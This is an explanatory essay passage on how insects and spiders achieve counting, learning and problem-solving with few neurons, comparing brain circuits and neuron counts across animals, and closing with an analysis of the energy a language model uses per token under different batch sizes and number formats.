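Giurfa describes an early study of counting in which honeybees matched a sample of two or three items to a display with the same number, even when the items' colour, shape and arrangement changed. They sometimes failed with four items and did worse with larger numbers. The limit is similar in *Portia*, which did not react differently to three prey and four.

Howard and colleagues (2018), in *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees*, later tested whether bees understand "more" and "less". They trained ten bees to choose the display with more shapes and ten to choose the one with fewer (Inverse), then offered a blank card. Bees trained to choose fewer shapes preferred the blank to a single shape 63 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 (Science News, *Bees join an exclusive crew of animals*). They did better when the other card had four or five shapes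 (Smithsonian Magazine), as expected if they treated the blank as the lowest number on a scale.

The difficulty is that a card with more shapes usually differs in other ways too. Suppose every card with shapes has the same total black area, *A*, divided into *n* equal squares. Each square has sides √(*A*/*n*) long, so their edges total 4√(*nA*). Four squares have twice as much edge as one, and a blank card has none. A bee that had learned to look for less edge would choose a blank card over one square, and would find it easier to choose the blank over five.

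*Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues, 2021) tested this with the same kind of cards. The 20 honeybees needed an average of 41 choices to get eight out of ten right. When two cards each had two shapes, bees trained to choose more shapes preferred the card with more edge, a wider covered area and a finer pattern of light and dark. In another test, these bees preferred a card with two shapes to a card with three shapes but less edge. Bees trained to choose fewer shapes did the reverse. In each test, roughly two-thirds of the choices followed the visual cues instead of the number. Three teams in Finland and China did the experiments separately.

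MaBouDi and colleagues also built a model with nine elements that responds only to spatial frequency, which is how finely light and dark alternate. The model had no way of counting, but it reproduced the results for zero. Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026) reply in *Stimuli that fit* that the earlier analysis left out the low spatial frequencies on which bees' coarse vision depends. When they included those frequencies, spatial frequency no longer explained the bees' choices. Zanon goes further in Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test*, saying that "what remains is actual sensitivity to number".

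The reply weakens the nine-element model, but an argument about spatial frequency cannot by itself explain why bees trained to choose the larger number chose two shapes over three in 2021. Edge length and the area the shapes covered also favoured that choice. Bees may have a sense of number that they use only when easier cues are missing. Settling this would require a test in which all the other cues favour one choice and number favours the other, as MaBouDi and colleagues recommend.

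A similar dispute followed a study of rhythm. In *Flexible, abstract rhythm perception in bumblebees* (2026), Zeng, Barron and colleagues report that bees learned to recognise patterns of flashing light and still recognised them when the flashes came faster or slower. Bees that had learned a pattern as vibrations could also recognise it as light. The first test involved 20 bees, according to Nautilus' *Bumblebees Bounce to the Beat* (2026).

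Yet the gaps between flashes apparently stayed at 100 milliseconds whatever the speed, as *Do bumble bees sense rhythmic patterns?* (2026) points out. If 200-millisecond flashes shrink to 100 milliseconds but the gaps stay the same, the rhythm changes as well as the speed. The bees may have recognised a fragment, such as two flashes of the same length in a row. *Duration discrimination in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris* (2025) showed that they can tell flashes of different lengths apart. *Rhythm abstraction in bumble bees remains inconclusive* (Ning, ten Cate and colleagues, 2026) sets out the objection formally. Three of the four researchers behind the rhythm study had also worked on the 2021 critique of bee counting, which warned against this kind of overlooked cue.

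### Learning by watching

*Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (Loukola, Perry and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which bees could get sugar water by moving a yellow ball to the centre of a platform, which is not part of their normal foraging. Ten bees watched a trained bee do this three times (Milius, 2017, *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal*). A second group saw a hidden magnet move the ball, and a third saw no movement and found the ball already at the centre with the reward. *Even bumblebees can learn to use tools, scientists show* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) reports the results when the bees tried the task themselves.

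| What the bees saw beforehand | Successful trials | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A trained bee moving the ball | 99% | 47 seconds |
| A magnet moving the ball | 78% | 84 seconds |
| No movement | 34% | 96 seconds |

Many bees in the magnet group learned most of the task without another bee to imitate, just by seeing that the ball moved and that sugar followed. The movements may also be less new to bees than they look. Dave Goulson, a bumblebee researcher at the University of Sussex, told Milius that bees drag nesting material backwards and sometimes remove grubs from the nest in a similar way.

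The observers did more than copy. During the demonstrations, the researchers had glued down the two balls nearest the centre, so the trained bee always moved the farthest one. In the test all three balls were loose, and most of the successful observers took the nearest. That ball was now black instead of yellow, so they can't have been looking for the right colour. Loukola and colleagues see the choice of the nearest ball as an improvement on what the bees had watched, but the bees might have taken it because they came across it first on their way to the goal, which would not require comparing distances.

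In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) used a harder task to test whether bees could learn from others something they could not work out alone. To open a box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned no reward, before it could push a red tab and uncover the sugar. Three colonies had access to the boxes without a trained bee, two for 36 hours spread over 12 days and one for 72 hours over 24 days, and no bee in them opened a box.

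Training a bee to open the box took about two days, and the researchers had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab for the first step. They then paired trained bees with 15 untrained observers for 30 to 40 sessions of up to 20 minutes each. Five observers learned to open the box without ever getting a reward for the first step, but only two of them later opened ten or more boxes by themselves.

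The observers may have learned in a fairly simple way. Some of the trained bees squeezed past both tabs in one movement, while others pushed the blue tab, walked or flew round, and then pushed the red one. Five of the ten observers paired with squeezers succeeded, and none of the five paired with the others did. Bridges and colleagues suggest that squeezing turned two steps into one, and that an observer following close behind made the same movement. It could then connect the movement with the sugar without understanding why the blue tab mattered.

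The sample is too small to prove that technique made a difference. If it made none, there would still be an 8 percent chance of all five successes falling among the squeezers' partners. The colony could also explain the failures in the other group, because four of its five observers came from a single colony where none of the six observers learned, including two with squeezers as partners. The main result is much firmer, because the colonies without a trained bee had several times as long with the boxes and never succeeded. Bridges and colleagues acknowledge that one bee in a million might still succeed alone.

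### A problem the bees had not met before

In June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore and colleagues reported a bumblebee version of a famous test in which chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a banana. Bees first learned that a blue artificial flower on the floor held sugar water. They also got used to a foam ball and learned to push it off the flower. The researchers then put the flower on the ceiling of an arena too low for flying. To reach it, a bee had to roll the ball into a pit below the flower and climb on top.

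Each bee had one attempt of up to 15 minutes. Prisco's *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* reports that 75 percent of the bees with the full preparation succeeded. Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* gives a similar figure, 16 out of 22. No bee succeeded in the two comparison groups, one familiar with the flower but not the ball and the other familiar with neither.

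The later experiments make two explanations unlikely. One is that the bee was just playing, since bumblebees roll balls even without a reward, and the ball happened to end up in the right place. The other is that the bee steered towards the blue it could see. The researchers used barriers to hide the flower from the ball's starting position, according to *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026). In the last experiment, the bee had to remember which of two hidden compartments had the flower. Raihani reports in *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?* that the bees overwhelmingly took the ball to the correct side.

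Raihani, who studies animal behaviour, finds these controls hard to dismiss but doubts that the bees solved the problem by reasoning. Only bees that had already moved the ball to get food solved it, so they may have relied on a learned association between moving the ball and eating. Bhambore's statement in the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* that the bees had never been trained to roll the ball is true only of rolling it to a target, since they had learned to push it aside for sugar.

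The comparison groups can't show whether familiarity with the ball is enough, because neither had learned that it was harmless without also learning that moving it could bring a reward. Testing this would require a group that had learned only that the ball was harmless. The association explains why a bee would start pushing the ball, but not why the bee would move it to a place it couldn't see. To do that, the bee needs some memory of the goal and a way to direct the ball towards it. The result is stronger evidence of combining separate pieces of experience to solve a new problem than any yet reported for *Portia*.

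### Where they fail

Many bees fail at even simple learning tasks. In *The impact of landscape complexity and composition on honey bee visual learning*, 934 honeybees could choose between a yellow strip with sugar and a blue one without. By the fifth trial, when learning had levelled off, just over 600 of them, about two thirds, chose yellow.

Bumblebees can also fail to apply a learned matching rule to new colours. Chow, Lehtonen and colleagues (2022), in *Prior associations affect bumblebees' generalization performance in a tool-selection task*, trained bumblebees to roll a ball to a goal of the same colour and then introduced a new colour. Bees trained with blue and yellow did very well with orange-red, but those trained with blue and orange-red did no better than chance with yellow, and those trained with yellow and orange-red failed with blue. If the bees had a fully general idea of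 "same", their success should not have depended so much on which colours they learned first.

Bees may also abandon a general rule after learning it. MaBouDi, Solvi and Chittka (2020), in *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic*, rewarded bumblebees for choosing the larger or the smaller of two sizes. Over 30 training bouts, the bees switched from comparing sizes to repeating a choice that had just been rewarded and changing after one that had not. Their scores kept rising, so a researcher looking only at those would have concluded that the bees were getting better at comparing sizes.

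McWaters, Kearsley and colleagues (2026) found in *Bumble bees that follow a stricter routine innovate less* that bumblebees in a cluttered arena took longer to find unfamiliar artificial flowers and were less likely to land on them. They suggest that coping with the clutter may use up some of the bees' mental capacity. Most of the successes described here took place in small, bare arenas with one task at a time. *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions* lists an experiment in which black garden ants showed interference from conflicting information in a task modelled on the Stroop test, where people are slow to name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue.

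Nobody has confirmed that *Bombus terrestris*, the species in the ball and puzzle-box experiments, passes on learned traditions in the wild. Its colonies usually die out within a year, leaving young queens with little chance to learn from experienced foragers. It is also unclear how much the ball-rolling bees understand about balls. Bhambore told Scientific American that the next step is to offer bees several objects, only some of which would work, and see whether they choose one that does.

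## How so few neurons can be enough, and what more neurons add

Biologists have traced several abilities of small brains to particular circuits, mostly in the fruit fly, where they can map every connection and switch chosen neurons on or off. Nobody has mapped a jumping spider's brain in such detail, so explanations of *Portia*'s behaviour still rely heavily on studies of insects, on models and on what the spider's eyes can see.

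### How a fly labels and remembers a smell

A fly that receives an electric shock while smelling an odour later avoids that odour and, to some extent, similar ones. The memory forms in the mushroom body, a paired structure in the brain. *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* (Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha, 2017) describes the circuit as an algorithm.

The fly has about 50 types of smell receptor, each with its own channel into the brain. The circuit first brings the channels' overall activity to a similar level for every smell, so that a faint smell and a strong one produce much the same pattern. On each side of the brain, the channels then connect to about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell adds up the signals from about six channels, chosen largely at random. A single neuron called APL inhibits all the Kenyon cells, so that only the most active 5 percent,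 about 100 cells, keep firing and serve as the brain's label for the smell.

If the smell is banana, a few channels fire much faster than the rest, and the ten busiest account for about half of all the activity. For simplicity, we can treat those ten as on and the other 40 as off. A Kenyon cell that samples six channels at random then has 1.2 active inputs on average. Of the 2,000 cells, about 1,829 have two or fewer active inputs, 149 have three, and 22 have four or more. Inhibition silences all but those 22 and the 78 most strongly driven of the 149.

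An unrelated smell activates a different set of 100 cells, only about five of which also belong to the label for banana. Smells overlap much more in the input channels they activate. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024) cites experiments in which the average odour activated 59 percent of the input neurons but only 6 percent of the Kenyon cells. A smell that shares most of banana's most active channels will also share many of its Kenyon cells, so similar smells get similar labels.

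The fibres of the Kenyon cells run through 15 compartments, where they connect to output neurons that steer the fly towards a smell or away from it. If the fly gets a shock while it smells banana, the punishment triggers the release of dopamine in compartments whose output neurons promote approach. The dopamine reaches every Kenyon cell there but weakens only the synapses of cells that have just fired.

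If the shock halves the strength of those 100 synapses, the smell of banana then gives the approach neurons half as much input as before. The neurons that promote avoidance still receive their full input, so the fly turns away. A similar smell that shares 60 of the 100 cells would give the approach neurons 70 percent of their former input, and an unrelated smell that shares five would give them 97.5 percent. Reward instead weakens the synapses that promote avoidance.

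This explains why the brain doesn't use a single cell for each smell. With one cell each, 2,000 Kenyon cells could label only 2,000 smells, and the fly would miss a smell whenever its cell failed to fire. Similar smells would also share no cells, so the fly couldn't apply what it learned about one to another. If too many cells were active, the fly would apply what it learned to smells that have nothing to do with the shock. Parnas and colleagues describe experiments that support this account, in which more Kenyon cells respond to each odour in flies without APL's inhibition, and these flies are worse at learning to tell similar odours apart.

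The circuit is small and simple. *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* counts 34 output neurons on each side of the brain. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2020) later reported 14 more types. A computer imitating the fan-out to the Kenyon cells would need only about 12,000 additions per smell and no multiplications.

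Dasgupta and colleagues tested the algorithm on the standard computing problem of finding the items in a collection that most resemble a given one. They compared it with a conventional method that also gives similar items similar labels, and scored each on how well its ranking matched the true nearest neighbours. With very short labels and the same number of arithmetic operations, the fly's method scored 32.4 percent on a set of images, against 17.7 percent for a version that performs like the conventional method. With more simulated Kenyon cells, which brought the design closer to the fly's real circuit, it scored 44.8 percent on a set of handwritten digits, against 16.0 percent for the conventional method. The design is therefore useful outside the fly, although a search method is far from a complete visual system.

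The wiring is not entirely random. *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila* reports that channels for food smells spread across all classes of Kenyon cell, while channels for pheromones, the chemical signals animals send each other, converge on one class. The exact share of input neurons connected to each Kenyon cell may not matter much. In locusts, each of some 50,000 Kenyon cells receives input from about half of the input neurons, compared with 5 percent in the fly. *Effect of Circuit Structure on Odor Representation in the Insect Olfactory System* (Rajagopalan and Assisi, 2020) reports that both arrangements can separate similar odours in a model.

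Flies also use this design for sight. Li and colleagues found that about 8 percent of Kenyon cells receive mainly visual input. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that these cells also sample their inputs at random. It is still unclear how such a code could represent whole objects.

### A compass that stores one angle

A fly can keep track of which way it is facing, even in the dark, with a circuit that stores a single angle. The neurons that store the angle branch in a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the brain and divide the ring into 16 wedges. Activity is concentrated in one patch, which moves around the ring as the fly turns, so its position indicates the fly's heading. The neurons in the patch excite one another and suppress activity elsewhere in the ring, which keeps the patch in place when the fly stops turning.

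Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, worked out how turning moves the patch. A second group of neurons receives signals from the compass neurons and sends them back to the ring one step to the side. The neurons in this group on one side of the brain fire more when the fly turns left, and those on the other side fire more when it turns right. A turn therefore adds excitation to one edge of the patch, which moves the patch around the ring. In this way the circuit integrates the fly's small turns, adding them up to give the total change in direction.

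Theorists long assumed that this required many neurons. In a small ring, the patch should settle at a few preferred angles, like a marble rolling into the dips of a bumpy track, so it would drift when the fly stood still and get stuck during slow turns. In *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables with a handful of neurons*, Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) looked for these faults in flies walking on a floating ball in darkness and found no sign of either in the best-performing flies.

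They then showed mathematically that a ring of four neurons can hold any angle, provided the excitation between neighbours has exactly the right strength. In their model, a ring of *N* neurons has *N* − 3 suitable strengths. For six neurons, these are 12, 4 and 2.4 in the model's units, while at strengths of 6 or 3 the dips return. A larger ring stores an angle more dependably, because the margin for error around a suitable strength and the resistance to random noise both grow in proportion to the number of neurons. It is unknown whether real flies rely on such precise tuning, and the flies in the experiment could not move their heads.

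A compass like this could give flies the remembered direction they need when a stripe disappears. It might also explain how *Portia* notices that a path leads away from hidden prey, but not how it chooses the right path from the tower.

### Movement in place of computation

An animal that moves its eyes or body can inspect a scene in pieces, using the same neurons for each piece. This takes fewer neurons than analysing the whole scene at once. In *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues (2025) modelled how bees might do this when they fly past a flower or a pattern.

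The simulated bee takes five overlapping snapshots as it moves sideways. Each snapshot activates 5,625 light receptors, which feed 625 artificial neurons and then 250 more. Signals from earlier snapshots are delayed longer, so that all five sets reach the next layer of 50 neurons at the same time. After exposure to images of flowers and landscapes, without any reward, each of these 50 neurons came to respond to an edge at a particular angle moving in a particular direction. They send their signals to a simplified mushroom body, which learns from reward and punishment.

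The researchers trained the model to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign. Its success depended heavily on how it moved.

| How the simulated bee scanned the pattern | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Lower left corner, normal speed | at least 98% |
| Lower half, normal speed | at least 96% |
| Three times the normal speed | 70% |
| Whole pattern, normal speed | 60–63% |
| No movement | 60% |

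Real bumblebees also tend to scan the lower part of these patterns. Scanning only part of the pattern helped because that part produced more distinct responses to the two signs. The model could also learn to recognise a human face, but it failed when the researchers turned the faces upside down.

The model could still perform better than chance on these tasks with the layer of 50 neurons reduced to 36. In the University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning*, Lars Chittka, one of the researchers, calls the numbers needed "staggeringly small". But 36 counts only the narrowest layer in the visual part of the model. The receptors and the other two layers add 6,500 units, and the mushroom body adds more. The model also failed to recognise how stripes at different angles are arranged in the four quarters of a pattern, which real bees can learn to do. Bees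 must combine local details in some way that the model cannot.

*Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons to Estimate Numerosity* (2019), by Vera Vasas and Chittka, describes a much smaller model for counting. A simulated bee flies close to the items and inspects them one by one. Each item changes the brightness the bee sees, and the network counts these changes. The network can therefore count the items without recognising them or comparing whole images.

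Bumblebees do seem to inspect items one by one, as they did in an experiment that MaBouDi and colleagues cite. The model shows that four neurons can keep a tally once the bee's movements have put the items in sequence, but other neurons have to process the light, steer the bee to each item and keep it from visiting the same one twice. The model doesn't show whether bees in the experiments were counting or using cues such as edge length.

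Jumping spiders save neurons by dividing the work between two kinds of eyes. The secondary eyes detect motion across a 350-degree band, while the principal eyes see sharply but cover only about 5 degrees at a time. Seeing the whole band that sharply would take about 70 times as many receptors as the principal eyes have, along with the neurons to process their signals.

Each pair of eyes also connects to its own area of the brain. In vertebrates, areas late in visual processing combine the movements of separate dots into biological motion. Because a jumping spider can recognise such motion with its front secondary eyes alone, De Agrò and colleagues think its brain may do this much earlier, in an area that serves a single pair of eyes. The rest of the brain would then receive a signal that something is moving like an animal, without having to detect this from the raw image. The researchers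 suggest that this division of labour is a way to cope with a small brain, though they inferred the division from the spiders' turns and did not record from neurons.

Even walking is controlled largely outside the brain. A wiring map of a fly's whole central nervous system, published in June 2026, shows that each leg's circuits mostly control that leg and communicate with the other legs' circuits, according to Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*. The brain can influence these circuits without directing every step.

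### Inherited wiring and its price

A newly hatched spider or newly emerged adult fly has little time to learn, so much of its circuitry has to work from the start. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* compares the main neurons of one such circuit, the insect compass, in a praying mantis, a cockroach, a locust, an earwig, an army ant and a sweat bee. Some of these lineages separated 400 million or more years ago, yet the neurons connect the same regions in almost the same pattern. Each insect inherits the layout of the compass and only has to learn how it relates to the surroundings.

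The pattern of inputs to the Kenyon cells differs from fly to fly, so development can follow an inherited general rule, such as giving each cell about six inputs, instead of specifying 12,000 separate connections. Learning is also simpler when the output neurons already lead to approach or avoidance. The fly can already walk away from a smell and only has to learn which smells to avoid.

The tradeoff is a narrower range of abilities. The compass stores an angle but not a map, and the four-neuron counter works only if the bee flies past each item. Evolution has already fixed much of what these circuits do, so an animal can't easily use them for something new.

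Inspecting things in sequence is also slow. A scene 60 degrees wide and 30 degrees high contains 72 patches of 5 by 5 degrees. At one second per patch, a jumping spider would need more than a minute to inspect them all, whereas a person can get the gist of a scene in a fraction of a second. This may be one reason *Portia* spends minutes looking before it sets off. Scanning faster reduces accuracy, as it did in the bee model.

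Small circuits also have few backup neurons. In Stolte (2021), *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, the neuroscientist Wulfila Gronenberg says that a small insect may have only one or a few neurons for a function to which vertebrates devote thousands or tens of thousands. Having more neurons allows greater precision and makes losing one matter less, whereas a fly that loses APL on one side of its brain has no other neuron there to do the same job.

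### More of the same, or something new?

Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argued in *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009) that larger brains mostly contain more copies of similar circuits. Large animals need larger neurons to carry signals over longer distances, which accounts for some of the extra size. Larger eyes have more receptors, and each new part of the image needs its own processing circuit. The extra circuits add detail, storage and parallel processing. Chittka and Niven doubted that these gains alone produce new kinds of behaviour, and thought the way circuits connect might matter more.

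The circuits described above mostly fit this view. Extra neurons make the compass steadier, extra visual circuits reduce the need to scan, and extra Kenyon cells make room for more separate memories. Ants have fewer neurons than bees and wasps, and Gronenberg attributes this to the demands of flight and vision rather than to intelligence. But Chittka helped build both bee models, so they do not independently support his argument.

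The mushroom body also shows that neuron count alone is a poor guide to ability. According to *Dopamine- and Tyrosine Hydroxylase-Immunoreactive Neurons in the Brain of the American Cockroach*, a honeybee has about 170,000 Kenyon cells on each side of its brain and an American cockroach has about 200,000, the highest count reported for any insect. No published experiment shows cockroaches matching bees on tasks that involve rules or tools. Cockroaches may have untested abilities, or their extra cells may serve other purposes, such as smell.

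Adding more circuits of the same kind can make new tasks possible. If a problem requires keeping four facts in mind at once, an animal with room for only three will fail however long it tries, but room for a fourth may let it succeed using the same basic operations. Noorman and colleagues suggest that larger networks may be able to store more variables, or more complicated ones, than researchers had thought. Chittka and Niven's argument is therefore compatible with large differences in what animals can do. They mainly warn against assuming that every such difference needs a new kind of circuit.

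### Neuron number in birds and mammals

The evidence that neuron number matters is better for birds and mammals. Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 36 species for *The evolution of self-control* (2014). In one test, an animal had to reach food in a transparent tube by going round to an open end instead of bumping into the side. Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain size predicted the scores better than brain size relative to body size.

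Ravens are an exception to the rule about brain size. Can Kabadayi and colleagues reported in 2016 that ravens passed the tube test every time, as chimpanzees had, although a chimpanzee's brain is more than 25 times as heavy. The gap in neuron count is much smaller, which makes the result less surprising. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, reports that a raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex and some nearby structures. Estimates for the chimpanzee's cortex are around six billion. Because both species got perfect scores, the test can't show whether chimpanzees would do better at something harder.

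In a broader study, *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size in birds* (2022), Daniel Sol and colleagues compared 111 species using records of wild birds trying new foods or new ways of feeding. They found more innovation in species with more neurons in the pallium. Herculano-Houzel argued in 2017 that the number of neurons in the cortex or pallium is the best available anatomical predictor of cognitive ability across birds and mammals.

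These are correlations, and animals with more neurons may also differ in lifespan, diet and how much they learn from others. The relationship also can't be extended proportionally to arthropods, since *Portia* chooses detours with perhaps a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a raven has in its pallium alone. The two animals face different versions of the detour problem and may solve them in different ways.

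Elephants show why the location of neurons matters. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported in *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014) that an African elephant's brain had 257 billion neurons, three times the usual estimate for humans. About 97.5 percent were in the cerebellum, and only 5.6 billion were in the cortex. Elephants rank well below humans when only cortical neurons are counted, but choosing that measure after seeing that the total puts elephants above humans makes the theory harder to test.

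Whales are a more serious problem because their high counts come from the cortex itself. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), Heidi Mortensen and colleagues used stereology to estimate an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, the main part of the cortex, of long-finned pilot whales. That is well above the 10 to 21 billion reported for the human cortex. Herculano-Houzel's group had expected only a few billion, based on how neuron number increases with brain size in related land mammals. Until someone counts the same whale brains with both stereology and the group's own method, we won't know how much of the disagreement comes from the counting. If the higher figure is right, pilot whales either have considerable abilities that nobody has tested or use their cortical neurons very differently from people.

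Some people concerned with animal welfare have proposed using neuron counts to estimate moral weight, meaning how much an animal's wellbeing should count compared with a human's. If moral weight were proportional to neuron count, an elephant would count three times as much as a person, and a honeybee between one 90,000th and one 140,000th as much as a person. In *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* (2022), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Adam Shriver objects that intelligence is not the same as the capacity to suffer, and that there is little evidence that more neurons make feelings more intense. Many neurons, such as those in the elephant's huge cerebellum, may also have nothing to do with feelings. Shriver concludes that neuron counts should be at most one of several kinds of evidence about moral weight.

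## What it costs to run an artificial neural network

A language model can use anything from a fraction of a joule to more than 50 joules to produce one token, depending on the model, the hardware and how many requests share it.

### From one token to the next

A language model first processes the whole prompt, many tokens in parallel. It then generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

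To produce a token, the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory, layer by layer, and uses them to compute each layer of artificial neurons from the one before. The last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and feeds it back into the model to produce the next one.

Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for judging language models by the energy they use per token, uses the same rule. A model with 32 billion parameters, all active, performs about 64 billion FLOP per token.

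The model also has to take earlier tokens into account. It caches intermediate results for each one and rereads them at every step, so it doesn't have to process the tokens again. When the text is long, this rereading adds a lot of memory traffic.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses energy measurements for Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) widely used to run language models. One FLOP takes 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and fetching one bit from the chip's main memory takes 11.68 picojoules. A 16-bit parameter therefore takes 187 picojoules to fetch but only about 1 to use. For the 32-billion-parameter model, fetching the parameters takes 6 joules per token, and the arithmetic takes 0.03 joules.

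The paper counts six FLOP per parameter, the usual number for training, but even at that count, fetching would take 60 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Such ratios depend on the type of memory and the operation, so they can differ greatly from the 64,000 to 1 for fetching two numbers and adding them.

The chip has to keep fetching parameters because it can store few of them near its arithmetic units. By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, an H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory but only 84 megabytes of faster storage closer to those units. The 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes. Reading it once takes 19 milliseconds even at the H100's top speed of 3.3 terabytes a second, while the arithmetic for one token could finish in less than a tenth of a millisecond. A chip serving one user therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for data.

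In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) observed this bottleneck on a server with two newer Nvidia GPUs. When a 27-billion-parameter model worked on one maths problem at a time, each GPU drew about 420 watts and the model generated 48 tokens a second. Limiting each GPU to 400 watts did not slow the model down, as expected if memory was limiting its speed. At a limit of 300 watts, the model generated tokens only a third as fast and used 2.5 times as much energy per token as at 400 watts, partly because the rest of the server drew power for longer.

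A chip draws some power even when it has no work to do. The two GPUs used 17.5 joules per token on the maths problems. At the H100's rates, fetching the parameters would take about 5 joules and the arithmetic 0.03. This comparison is rough because the newer GPUs have a different kind of memory, but much of the remaining energy probably went to keeping the chips on.

During coding tasks, the server drew an average of 1,406 watts, of which the GPUs took 785. Two ordinary processors took 333, their memory 14, and fans, power conversion and other parts 274. The building also needs energy for cooling and for distributing power. *Position* puts this overhead at 56 percent of the computing equipment's own energy use in an average data centre and 8 or 9 percent at the best sites. In an average data centre, the GPUs in this server would get about 36 percent of the total power. Ostrovsky likewise reports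 that less than half the power in an AI data centre reaches the AI chips.

### How batching shares the cost

With batching, a chip applies each parameter it fetches to many requests. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

*E*(*b*) = (*mb* + *k*)/*b* = *m* + *k*/*b*

where *b* is the batch size, or the number of requests the chip handles together. The energy for loading the parameters, *k*, is the same however many requests share it, while *m* is the extra energy each request needs for its own token.

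*Where Do the Joules Go?* reports measurements of Qwen 3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, running on Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100. For ordinary conversation, the GPU used 0.209 joules per token with a batch of 128 and 0.151 with a batch of 512. These two measurements are enough to estimate *k* and *m*. The difference between them, 0.058 joules, must equal *k*(1/128 − 1/512), so *k* is 9.9 joules. Subtracting 9.9/512 from 0.151 gives 0.132 joules for *m*.

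| Batch size | Loading parameters, *k*/*b* (joules) | Each request's own cost, *m* (joules) | Energy per token (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 0.132 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 1.24 | 0.132 | 1.37 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.132 | 0.44 |
| 128 | 0.077 | 0.132 | 0.209 |
| 512 | 0.019 | 0.132 | 0.151 |

The estimate for *k* is plausible, because fetching the parameters alone would take about 6 joules on an H100, and the chip uses power for other things while it does so. But two measurements aren't enough to test the formula, and the first three rows apply it well outside the range of batch sizes used to fit it. The table mainly shows why the savings level off. A batch of 128 cuts the energy per token by 98 percent compared with a single user, but going from 512 to an infinite batch would cut the energy per token at 512 by only 13 percent.

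Luo and colleagues measured the effect by increasing the rate of requests to their server. When the rate rose from one request a second to 16, the server's output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens a second, but its power use rose only from 1,185 to 1,375 watts. Energy per token therefore fell from 2.96 joules to 0.92. On the maths problems, which the model handled one at a time, the same server used 29.8 joules per token, 32 times as much as at 16 requests a second.

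Operators can't keep increasing the batch, because larger batches make each user wait longer for the next token and each request needs memory for its own cache. When Qwen 3 32B reasoned at length about science questions, the caches grew so large that the biggest possible batch fell from 512 to 128. Each token also used more energy at the same batch size of 128, 0.312 joules instead of 0.209. If loading the parameters took the same energy as before, the extra energy per request, *m*, must have risen from 0.132 to 0.235 joules.

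### Energy per operation on current chips

Each FLOP takes 0.52 picojoules on an H100, so the chip could perform 1.9 trillion FLOP per joule if it did nothing but arithmetic. Running a language model is much less efficient. Even on the newer B200, Qwen 3 32B with a batch size of 512 used 0.151 joules to perform 64 billion FLOP, or about 420 billion FLOP per joule. With a single user, the formula above gives only about 6 billion FLOP per joule.

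Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey that Olin-Ammentorp analyses perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, the low end of that paper's range for the brain. The chips that approach or exceed this figure mostly use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but take less energy to multiply and move. A chip's efficiency rating is therefore of little use without the number format, and it can be far higher than the chip's efficiency when running a language model.

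Storing parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data the chip has to fetch. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Zeyu Yang and Wes Armour compared, on heavily loaded GPUs, 28 pairs of models that differed only in this way. The 8-bit versions used about a quarter less energy and scored almost the same on benchmarks.

With small batches of 8 to 16, however, the 8-bit versions in *Where Do the Joules Go?* used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30 percent. Loading the parameters dominates with small batches, and 8-bit parameters contain less data to load. But converting between number formats took extra operations, and the small batches did not give the chips enough work to benefit from faster 8-bit arithmetic. Results also depend on the format and software. *Position* cites measurements on a model of about 65 billion parameters in which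 4-bit numbers cut the energy per token from 3.5 joules to 1.2 with a batch of eight.

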